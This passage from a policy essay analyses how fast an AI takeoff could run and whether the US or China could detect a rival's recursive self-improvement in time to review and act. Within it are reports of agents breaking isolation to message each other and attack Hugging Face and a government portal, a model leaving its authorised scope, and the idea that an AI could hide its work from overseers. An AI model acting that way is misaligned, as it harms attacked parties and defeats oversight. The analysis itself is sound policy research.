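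Training a leading model can also take three months or more, which by itself seems to rule out a takeoff of days if every generation has to be trained from scratch. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines both training time and costly experiments and concludes that there are possible ways around them. For example, a developer could keep improving an existing model after its main training, or find methods that reach the same ability with less training. Nobody knows how much either could help.

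If training does become more efficient, a takeoff would speed up as it went on. Suppose the first generation takes 90 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first five generations would take about 174 days, and all later generations, however many there are, would fit into the next six days. Real systems would reach some limit first, but the example shows how a takeoff that lasts months could still end in a few days of very rapid change. Some of the disagreement over whether a takeoff would last months or days may come from people thinking of different parts of the same process.

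Some tasks will probably resist automation for a while, and some need data that only the outside world can supply. AI can test a change to a program and see at once whether it helped, but biology requires slower and noisier experiments. These delays affect T, the length of the takeoff up to the point of no return, because a decisive advantage has to work outside the data centre. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if laboratory work, supply chains and regulation remain slow. They also note that AI might become superhuman at cyberattack or mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything else. If cyber superiority alone were decisive, the point of no return could come early.

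### The feedback condition

Economists summarise the struggle between a growing AI workforce and harder problems in one number, r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Progress then accelerates if

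**r > 1**

When r is exactly 1, the larger workforce just offsets the harder problems, and progress continues at a constant rate. When r is below 1, progress slows down. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so each takes about 35% longer than the last when r is 0.7, 11% less time when r is 1.2, and 28% less when r is 1.9.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three subfields of AI and obtained central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate from these values that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, provided that r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

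Their figure of a year and a half depends heavily on the inputs. In the simplest version of the equation, if software efficiency is growing tenfold a year when full automation begins, the pace of improvement is ten times faster after ten months with r at 1.9, and after more than two years with r at 1.2. If efficiency is only tripling each year at the start, this takes about 21 months and almost five years, respectively. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of both growth rates. With r at 1.2, efficiency would have to be a million times higher by the time the pace had risen tenfold, compared with about 130 times higher with r at 1.9. It is unknown whether a millionfold improvement is possible on existing chips.

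The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show why automation alone does not guarantee one. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning acceleration that continues without more people or chips, also covers the present stage, when humans still do much of the work. It multiplies three quantities:

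**return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI ability > 1**

The return to research is the same quantity as r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and use the record of past models to estimate the last term at about 6.5. The condition then holds only if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, based on how much engineers say AI helps them.

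Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.6. At that value, AI speeds up research, but the acceleration would fade without more people and chips. After full automation, doubling software efficiency would roughly double the workforce. If experiments did not hold research back, the product of the last two numbers would then be about 1, and the result would depend on r. Estimates of r run from 1 to 1.9, close enough to the threshold that a small error could change the forecast from steady growth to an explosion.

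Acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of AI development more than others. If the low-level programs that run on chips use them at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and further progress has to come from elsewhere. Acceleration could also be narrow, with AI becoming extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but improving less at the tasks that matter to an economy or an army. In either case, a rival could see a real acceleration that would not lead to superintelligence.

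*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold using a reproduction number, as in epidemics. Above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement in later development cycles. The number can rise above 1 at any level of AI ability, and before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold for other reasons, such as heavy spending on chips. T also depends on the length of each cycle, because the same gains take far longer with three-month cycles than with three-day cycles.

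### What the forecasts assume

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought turned the feedback condition into probabilities by running many simulations. The simulations start when AI can fully automate AI research, and they vary three uncertain inputs. The first is the immediate jump in the pace of software progress, which they put between twofold and 32-fold. The second is r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress slows down in some simulations and explodes in others. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

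They estimate a probability of about 60% that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Estimating the length of a takeoff from these figures also requires a guess about how many years of ordinary progress separate an automated researcher from superintelligence. If the gap is three years, a takeoff of under a year is more likely than not, but if it is ten, such a takeoff is unlikely.

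The weakest input is the estimate of the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden based it on interviews about possible efficiency gains and asked reviewers to check the results. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them agreed with a critic that the range should be much wider, which would give more probability to very dramatic explosions.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a faster takeoff. For each step towards superintelligence, the group estimated how long human researchers would need with a fixed stock of chips, then divided by the speed-up it expected from AI. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and makes research five times faster. By August it matches the best AI researchers and makes research 25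 times faster. The speed-up reaches 250 times by November, and superintelligence arrives in December. The takeoff lasts about nine months, and its last step takes about one month.

The length of a takeoff depends on how much faster AI works than people. A step that would take people 20 years takes one month at 250 times their pace, but almost ten months at 25 times. Scarce chips would slow the later steps most, because by then an enormous AI workforce would be sharing a limited supply of experiments.

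Later work by the group has mostly changed the takeoff's starting date. Its *AI Futures Model* of December 2025 put the full automation of programming about three years later than the original forecast had. The group has since moved back towards that forecast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, whose title says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". A different starting date need not change how long the takeoff lasts, but it does affect how many chips are available when it begins.

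| Source | When the clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | AI reaches human level | Minutes, hours or days (a definition) |
| *AI 2027* | AI matches the best programmers | Superintelligence in about 9 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI fully automates AI research | About 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress in under 1 year |
| Chan and colleagues | AI fully automates AI research | Tenfold pace within about 1.5 years, if no new bottleneck appears |
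| Hendrycks and Khoja | A recursion begins | Superintelligence in months to years |

The calculated results are compatible with "months to years", although months deserve as much attention as years. None supports a complete takeoff in hours or days, which would need a breakthrough that developers could apply to a finished model without long training or large experiments. A takeoff of weeks is harder to exclude, since Davidson and Houlden allow for a very large jump at the start. It is more plausible if takeoff is measured from a late starting point, when AI already does most of the research.

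### What AI companies measured in 2026

Until recently, there was almost no data to test these takeoff models against. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues give the starting value as 1% in March and describe Claude-led research as work that AI completes on its own with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index is not an independent measurement.

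A rise in the share of work that AI leads from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is fast, but it speeds up research less than it appears to. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90% of the time it takes. These estimates treat the share of work as a share of time, which is only roughly right, and they leave out AI's help with work it does not lead.

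Other indicators show a similar gap between activity and progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In surveys that Cunningham and colleagues report, technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and staff in an Anthropic survey put theirs at about four times. Yet in its September 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. More code does not mean proportionally better research, people may misjudge their own productivity, and experiments still have to wait for chips. We would expect this gap if bottlenecks were already limiting progress.

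Some evidence points the other way. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% gain has been increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues believe newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They report tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI programming had grown 100-fold in six months.

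OpenAI's figure shows that AI is taking over more of the work, but it also means that research effort may be growing much faster than the threefold annual rate Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If software progress has not sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the loop is weaker than they calculated. They kept the older rate because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the research budget this spending represents. The companies could publish that share without revealing how their models work.

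As of September 2026, the best public estimate is that AI speeds up AI research, but that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. A government would say that the takeoff had begun if it dated the start from AI's first significant help with research, but not if it waited for a self-sustaining loop.

### What a month of delay concedes

Speed changes the value of time spent on deliberation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even a tenfold speed-up would put a decade of AI development into a year. The same conversion applies to shorter periods:

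**progress conceded = pace × delay**

If AI progress runs at ten times its former pace, a rival can make progress that would once have taken 300 days while a government spends 30 days on a review.

| Pace compared with before | 3-day delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 days | 60 days | 6 months |
| 10 times | 30 days | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 50 times | 5 months | 4 years | 12 years |

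These figures show how much more capable the rival's AI will be when the deliberation ends. They do not further reduce the slack, because T already allows for the acceleration. A government with 90 days left still has 90 days, however much its rival achieves in that time.

The table also holds the pace of progress constant, but in a takeoff it would rise. Chan and colleagues calculate a path on which the pace reaches ten times its old level after 18 months. If that path follows the simple feedback equation, the pace six months after full automation is still less than one and a half times its old level, and a rival makes about 45 days of progress, measured at the old pace, during a 30-day review. The rival makes about 80 days of progress if the review begins after a year, and more than 400 if it begins after 18 months, because the pace doubles again during the review.

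On this path, when a review begins matters far more than whether it lasts three weeks or five. AI progresses little during an early review, but the review has to rely on evidence of an acceleration still barely larger than ordinary variation. If the return to research falls below 1 along the way, the final months of very rapid progress never arrive.

### Delaney's trade-off

Delaney argues that sabotage makes sense only within a range of takeoff speeds. If takeoff is too fast, it catches the rival unawares, and if it is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, so the rival has no reason to attack. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years falls within that range and would probably give China time to notice American progress and respond.

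Converting a calendar lead into years of progress explains the slow end of this range. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States six months later. If both countries move at twice the old pace, that gap equals a year of progress at the old pace, which matters but is hardly decisive. At ten times the old pace, the same gap equals five years. China could still narrow the gap by stealing the leading model, or fall further behind if it lacked the chips to run as many AI researchers. How quickly a lead becomes decisive therefore depends on its initial size and how well the leader protects it.

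At the fast end, the main danger Delaney sees is an unexpected jump, perhaps from a large algorithmic breakthrough. He would find such a jump surprising because progress has been fairly steady. But people did nearly all the research while progress was steady, so that record is weaker evidence about a period in which AI does most of it.

"Months to years" is also a wide range for a government that wants to deliberate. Suppose it needs one month to detect a recursion and two weeks to carry out an attack. A three-month takeoff would leave six weeks to deliberate, and a two-year takeoff more than 22 months. Both cases fit Delaney's claim that China would have time to notice and respond, but a legislature that needed two months to reach a decision could do so only in the second.

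## How soon a rival would notice

How long a rival takes to notice depends first on which event we count from. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis quotes Dan Hendrycks's example of a "fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". The people running such a project would know when they had handed the research over to AI. An outsider might see no change that day, because the chips draw roughly the same power whether they answer customers' questions or test ideas for the next model.

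A foreign intelligence service therefore has to establish both what its rival can do and what it is doing. Evidence of ability, such as a large purchase of chips, usually arrives months before a recursion could begin, but evidence that one is under way may arrive weeks or months after it starts, if at all. The early evidence can't eliminate this delay, but analysts who already know which company and data centre to watch will need less time to detect a recursion.

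### Chips, buildings and power

AI chips come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory used with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

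Finding out where the chips are is harder. Epoch AI located the buildings that house 15% of them, but it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. An intelligence service with its own satellites and informants should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Analysts recognise these sites mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.

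As chips improve, a site small enough that analysts might miss it will provide more computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and notes that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. After five and a half years at that rate, 10 megawatts would provide the same computing power. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so on this trend a site near the limit of satellite detection could match 100,000 of them by about 2028, though the leading projects would have far more computing power by then.

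A determined state could also try to hide a large site underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that the main obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs still need a lot of hands-on repair. Builders would also need pressure vessels from a small group of manufacturers and power cables laid by ships whose movements are public. No single detection method rules out such a site, but several together make it much harder to conceal.

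The AI Futures Project has estimated how much computing power could stay hidden under Plan A, its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China to control AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects the two governments to be able to track down 98.5% of existing chips. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. Although that share is small, the group's median estimate for the secret project is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone finds it. The group says it remains very uncertain about these figures, which assume that the United States competently enforces the hypothetical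 deal.

A state in a hurry has less reason to hide its chips than these studies suppose. Its largest data centres will give it the fastest takeoff, and rivals probably already know where those are. Hendrycks and Khoja add that such data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily. If the recursion takes place at a known site, a rival's difficulty is telling what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a major AI company could look suspicious if it claimed to spend $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations. A company running a recursion would not need such an implausible cover story, because everyone expects an AI company to use computing power for AI research.

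### People, messages and releases

Changes in researchers' behaviour might reveal more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security features built into chips, predicts that intelligence agencies will watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes that suggest a secret project. If a dozen well-known scientists stop publishing and move to the same remote town, an agency might notice within weeks, but people also move for ordinary military contracts. Staff movements are better evidence of a new secret project than of automated research at an existing one, because automation might leave the same staff in place with less to do.

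Stolen messages and human sources could reveal a recursion within days of its start. An engineer's note about handing the research over to AI would be more informative than a year of satellite images. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and expect well-resourced states to get at their information. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American technology company's data centre. This supports the claim that spies can get in, but an intelligence service would need continuous access, which is much more than a single theft, to follow a recursion as it happened.

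In his AI Frontiers essay, Jason Ross Arnold judges Chinese laboratories much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because the leading Chinese firms have close ties to the state and China's security services face fewer legal limits on surveillance. But Chinese firms increasingly release models that anyone can download and examine, so American analysts can learn a good deal without spying.

Public releases are the most reliable evidence of what a model can do, but they usually come later than other evidence. A developer may test and use a model for months before selling it, and during a recursion it might sell nothing and use all its chips for research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a forbidden system's wider effects on society could come late if its owner used it only internally, for AI research. A government that waited for the economic or military effects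 of a recursion might therefore see nothing until the recursion was nearly over.

### Arnold's four problems

Arnold's general complaint is that MAIM depends on governments seeing each other's progress clearly, and he gives four reasons why they may not.

He worries most that governments will watch the wrong things. Computing power, chips and data centres are large and countable, but progress also comes from new algorithms and model architectures, and from more efficient ways of learning from data. These may exist only as a few files and the knowledge of a small team. Satellites cannot photograph them, and a spy who copies them still needs an expert to judge whether they matter.

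Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and hardware than leading American models required, which it credited partly to advances in algorithm design. Financial markets fell sharply. Arnold cites The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The publication inferred that American intelligence had not gone beyond initial research to warn them.

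Yet DeepSeek had hidden little. It had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and released V3, the base model for R1, in December. Anyone following the company had up to two months' notice. The surprise is evidence of slow interpretation, which better spying would not have fixed, at least as much as of poor access. R1 also caught up with American products rather than overtaking them, so officials had less reason to look for it than they would for recursive self-improvement.

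Arnold's second concern is that a sudden breakthrough could come too fast to detect. He doubts that espionage, or verification tools that do not exist yet, could identify it before the developer used it or lost control of it. His third is that the work is scattered. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some of them at several sites, and more work in allied countries. An intelligence service must divide its attention among them, although a fast takeoff needs so many chips that probably far fewer laboratories are plausible candidates.

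Finally, the spying that MAIM relies on can raise tensions. Access that lets an intelligence service monitor a model may also let it steal the model, and the victim cannot easily tell which the intruder wants. Each side therefore has reason to tighten secrecy. Arnold also expects disinformation that understates progress, perhaps produced with AI's help. A government that knew this might stop believing reassuring evidence altogether. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, as saying that he assumes China's "best is behind the curtain". That is a reasonable precaution, but someone who always assumes hidden progress cannot find out when they are wrong.

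Observers can make two errors, a false alarm or a missed threat. Combined with the choice between attacking and waiting, Arnold's argument gives four outcomes:

| | Rival is near superintelligence | Rival is doing something harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **State attacks** | It may stop or delay the rival, at the risk of retaliation | False alarm: an unjustified attack, with possible retaliation and escalation |
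| **State waits** | Missed threat: the rival may gain lasting dominance | No conflict, and time to gather better evidence |

Arnold's example of a missed threat is failing to detect that China had adopted a powerful new model architecture. A service can miss fewer threats by reacting to weaker signs, but it will raise more false alarms.

One sign is rarely enough for a well-founded judgement. Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival has begun a recursion at 5%, then observe a sign that appears in 90% of real recursions and 10% of harmless cases. The probability rises to only 32%, because harmless cases are much more common. A second, independent sign with the same rates raises it to 81%.

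The two signs have to be independent, and many pairs of signs are not. If China were building the cloud computing service in Arnold's example, it would buy chips, data centres and electricity together, so all three apparent warnings would have the same innocent explanation. A stolen message about automated research would be a much better second sign than another satellite image.

### The latest possible red line

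Abecassis objects to fully automated research as a red line because no state could wait any longer than that. A state that waited so long would have to monitor its rival more precisely and respond faster than he thinks is practically possible. The rival can also approach the line in small steps. If AI does 60% of the research this spring, 70% in summer and 80% in autumn, no single step looks like the moment to attack.

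Abecassis considers moving the line back to the development of AI capable of automated research. But new models tend to improve at many things at once, so a model intended to write better commercial software will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and a finished model can become much more capable through further training or software that lets it use tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting what the developers say to each other. Abecassis therefore prefers to draw the line much earlier, at chip manufacture or the concentration of computing power.

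Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and to be "discernible", but taking months does not mean that anyone would notice it in time. A six-month recursion could go unnoticed until the fifth month. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will see each other's AI progress clearly enough to recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

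Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, but rivals have not seemed eager to test it. Laws also restrain people despite deliberately using loose terms such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of NATO countries, which have not specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do before they shot it down. Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that they never would. If verbal warnings fail, mild sabotage can show the rival that it has gone too far.

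A vague threshold helps deter small steps, because a rival that does not know where the threshold is cannot safely stop just short of it. Vagueness helps much less with detection, because the state making the threat must still know what the rival is doing to decide when to act. It may even delay detection further, since analysts without an agreed definition can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a recursion has begun. A government could, however, define its threshold precisely for its own analysts and keep it secret from the rival.

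### Steady trends and withheld models

Delaney expects China to notice an American takeoff, both because of steady progress and because security at American companies is probably too weak to keep Chinese spies out. But he says many influential people in China seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and might misread accurate intelligence. He adds that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is harder than tracking how it develops.

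The public record supports the claim that progress has been steady. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its scores for individual models imply a rise of about 12 points a year between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 16 points a year from then until GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Because the trend has been this steady, a large jump should stand out.

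A gradual acceleration would not stand out for some time. On the path where AI progress reaches ten times its old pace 18 months after full automation, the index would gain about 8 points in the first six months instead of the usual 7, if it rose in proportion to the pace. Normal variation between releases would hide a one-point difference. After a year the index would have gained about 21 points instead of 14, which analysts could hardly miss, but only six of the 18 months would remain.

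A faster takeoff would become visible sooner, but after a larger share of it had passed. If progress reached ten times its old pace after six months rather than 18, the same gap of about 7 points would open after roughly five and a half months, leaving only about two weeks before the tenfold pace. The gap would appear even later in real scores, because the index can only move when Epoch AI has a new model to score.

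An earlier speed-up in AI progress was recognized late. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to show that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That was 20 months after the change. A government in a hurry would have accepted weaker evidence sooner, at the risk of mistaking a few good months for a lasting change.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes another measure that has lost precision in the range that matters. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level when METR evaluated it in March 2026.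 The tasks therefore cannot distinguish a model that handles two days of work from one that could run a research project for a month, a difference that would be central to any judgement about automated research.

In 2026, developers also had stronger models than the public could use. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, and began releasing it on 3 September. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released.

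Foreign observers could learn about each of these models without stealing anything, because the company announced its findings or someone talked to the press. That favours Delaney's view for American companies. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and it has customers and investors to impress, which a secret government project would not. The examples also exclude any strong models that outsiders have never heard of, and the number of those is unknown.

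### How long OpenAI took to notice

Two incidents at OpenAI show how long a developer can take to understand events on its own computers. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had left plenty of evidence. METR later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In the second incident, OpenAI learned in August of an 18 June intrusion into an Australian government portal, a delay of six to eleven weeks.

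A foreign service might detect a recursion sooner than OpenAI detected the incidents, even with far less access. The incidents involved behaviour that OpenAI had not intended and was not looking for, whereas a company that starts a recursion will usually do so on purpose, with a plan and a budget. A spy with access to the plan could know the start date in advance.

Outsiders also sometimes notice first, as in the Hugging Face attack, which the victim reported four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A foreign government might see the effects of an advanced AI, such as a wave of unusually skilful cyberattacks, before it knew the cause. It would then spend most of the lag working out what was responsible.

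OpenAI's delays are more informative about a recursion that begins without a clear decision. Staff might give AI systems more and more of the research and not notice for several weeks that human direction has become a formality. A spy reading their messages would find no announcement and might learn of the change only when the staff did. If the AI concealed what it was doing, it could mislead both the developer and the spy.

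### An estimate of the lag

No state has had to detect a recursion, so the ranges below for how long it would take are estimates. They combine the time until a first useful sign with the time needed to find a second one and analyse both.

| What the observer has | Estimated detection lag |
|---|---|
| A source inside the project, or steady access to its messages | 2 weeks to 2 months |
| Physical signs, staff movements and occasional leaks | 2 to 6 months |
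| Public test scores and releases alone | 6 months to a year |

The lowest figure is two weeks because OpenAI needed nine days to trace a public attack using its own records, and a foreign intelligence service would also have to confirm what its source said. The range for public scores follows from the 18-month path above. In a shorter takeoff, an observer who relied on public scores might notice with little or no time left to act.

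A reasonable estimate is that the United States or China would take one to six months to detect a fast takeoff in the other's leading project. China would probably take closer to one month, because American companies publish a great deal and have weak security. The United States would probably take closer to six if the Chinese project were a closed state one. China would take longer if the American companies improved their security, and a well-hidden project in either country could go undetected until it was too late to stop.

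## How long reviews, votes and inspections take

One to six months of the takeoff may pass before a government concludes that a rival has begun a recursion. Any review, vote or inspection has to fit into the time that remains. No government has publicly put an attack on an AI project through such steps, so the evidence on how long they take comes from nuclear, chemical and conventional crises.

### Six days in October 1962

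President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that a spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He met 14 advisers that morning and, as TIME recounts, agreed that the United States would have to bomb the missiles and invade the island. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead.

The change of course took about three days. In a recording from 18 October, excerpted in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*, Kennedy noted that opinion had switched during the day from a first strike to a blockade. Two months later, in The American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), he said that about 15 people had worked on the decision for five or six days and had frequently changed their views. He doubted that they would have chosen as prudently in the first 24 hours. Kennedy was defending his own decision, but the October recording confirms that the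 group changed its mind.

The review corrected expectations about the planned air strike rather than any mistake about the missiles, which the photographs showed clearly. On 21 October the general in charge of the strike told Kennedy that it would probably not destroy every known missile. The advisers never discovered that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, which those forces might have used against an invasion. The blockade avoided that danger because it was a mild first step that left harsher ones available. A government considering a maiming attack could likewise spend a few days asking whether sabotage would stop the project and what the rival would do next.

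While Kennedy deliberated over Cuba, the United States also lost the chance to strike before any of the missiles were ready. By 20 October the CIA judged that some could probably be fired. Kennedy could accept this because the United States already lived under the threat of Soviet missiles and could deter their use. A government that expected a rival to become too powerful to resist would find it harder to accept losing a week.

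Kennedy also had time because Khrushchev and Castro did not know the missiles had been discovered, and so did not know they needed to hurry. Prologue, the magazine of the National Archives, calls this the advisers' one great advantage. According to the JFK Library, the president kept to his official schedule to avoid arousing public concern. The Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* notes that the White House and the Kremlin ran the crisis with relatively little input from their bureaucracies. A small group can be quick and discreet, but its members may all make the same mistake. Kennedy recalled that his executive-branch advisers had unanimously supported the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba.

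One remedy is to have a second team of analysts review the evidence. In April 2011, shortly before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, American officials asked a few analysts new to the case to re-examine the evidence that he was living in a compound in Pakistan. They finished within days. Their lowest estimate of the probability that he was there was about 40%, far below the original analysts' estimates. President Obama still ordered the raid, but he knew how uncertain the evidence was.

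More time does not guarantee a better answer. Senators requested an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes before voting on war, and American intelligence agencies took almost three weeks in September 2002 to write it. The agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A Senate committee later found most of the main judgements overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Analysts at the State and Energy Departments had objected to parts of the nuclear assessment, but officials who already expected to find weapons gave their doubts little weight.

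### Whose attack is it?

In a crisis involving AI, a review may have to start by establishing who is responsible, which was never in doubt with the missiles in the Cuban crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise in which participants played the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council. RAND ran it four times with different groups, two of which included current or former senior officials in roles they knew at first hand.

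The players first learned of a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems across the country. Nobody could tell them who was responsible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response, including moves to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If AI agents had escaped human control, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the agents spread. They saw that they could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

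One week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had already acted against China would have antagonised a state whose help it now needed. Similarly, if a rival's government has lost control of its own AI, preventive sabotage without warning might turn a potential partner into an enemy.

Players in every run also worried about further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. But they identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government can take such steps while a review continues.

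The exercise is poor evidence on how long attribution takes, because its designers chose the one-week interval and supplied the answer. OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, even though it had the records. A foreign government might need longer, or never be sure.

### The lawyers' two questions

Lawyers reviewing a proposed attack consider whether force is necessary and whether the threat is imminent. Force is necessary only if other means have failed or would probably fail, according to Michael Schmitt's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), published in Articles of War by a West Point institute on the law of war. Imminence traditionally meant that an attack was about to begin. The classic statement of this rule, from a nineteenth-century dispute over a British raid on the steamer *Caroline*, requires a need for self-defence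 that leaves "no moment for deliberation". Read literally, the rule means that a threat is not yet imminent if the government has time to hold a vote.

Schmitt defends a looser standard, under which a state may use force in the last window of opportunity, even if the attack is still some way off. The opponent must be capable of attacking and irrevocably committed to doing so, and the defender must be about to lose its last chance to protect itself effectively. Applied to AI, this standard would require a worried government to use the time it had to try other means before striking. But if force becomes lawful only when that time has run out, none remains for a final check of the evidence.

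Kevin Jon Heller replies in Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) that at most four states (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and arguably Israel) have claimed such a right. The Non-Aligned Movement, with 120 members, has rejected any widening of self-defence. Heller also thinks the test is open to honest errors and use as a pretext. He points out that in 2022 Schmitt required the opponent to have the capability to attack, but after Israel struck Iran in June 2025, he thought it reasonable to count a capability that Iran might soon acquire. Heller asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year. His argument about what most states accept is persuasive. But according to Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense*, the United States adopted the last-window approach well over a decade ago, so American government lawyers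 might apply it whatever other states think.

AI research does not fit even the looser standard well. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering ordinary technological competition, and a government might argue that recursive self-improvement is different. It could draw on Articles of War's *Through the Looking Glass, Again*, which treats a state as having begun to commit itself to an attack if it builds an arsenal that threatens another state's existence and has the intent and capability to use it. But an AI system that does research is not yet an arsenal, and its owner may not intend to attack anyone.

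Corn and Jensen also find that much cyber sabotage may fall short of a use of force, and so not need to be justified as self-defence. Corrupting the data on which a rival trains its AI would probably fall into this category, though it might still break the rule against coercing another state in its internal affairs, depending on the aim and the method. A legal review is therefore a much stronger constraint on bombing a data centre than on secretly corrupting a training run.

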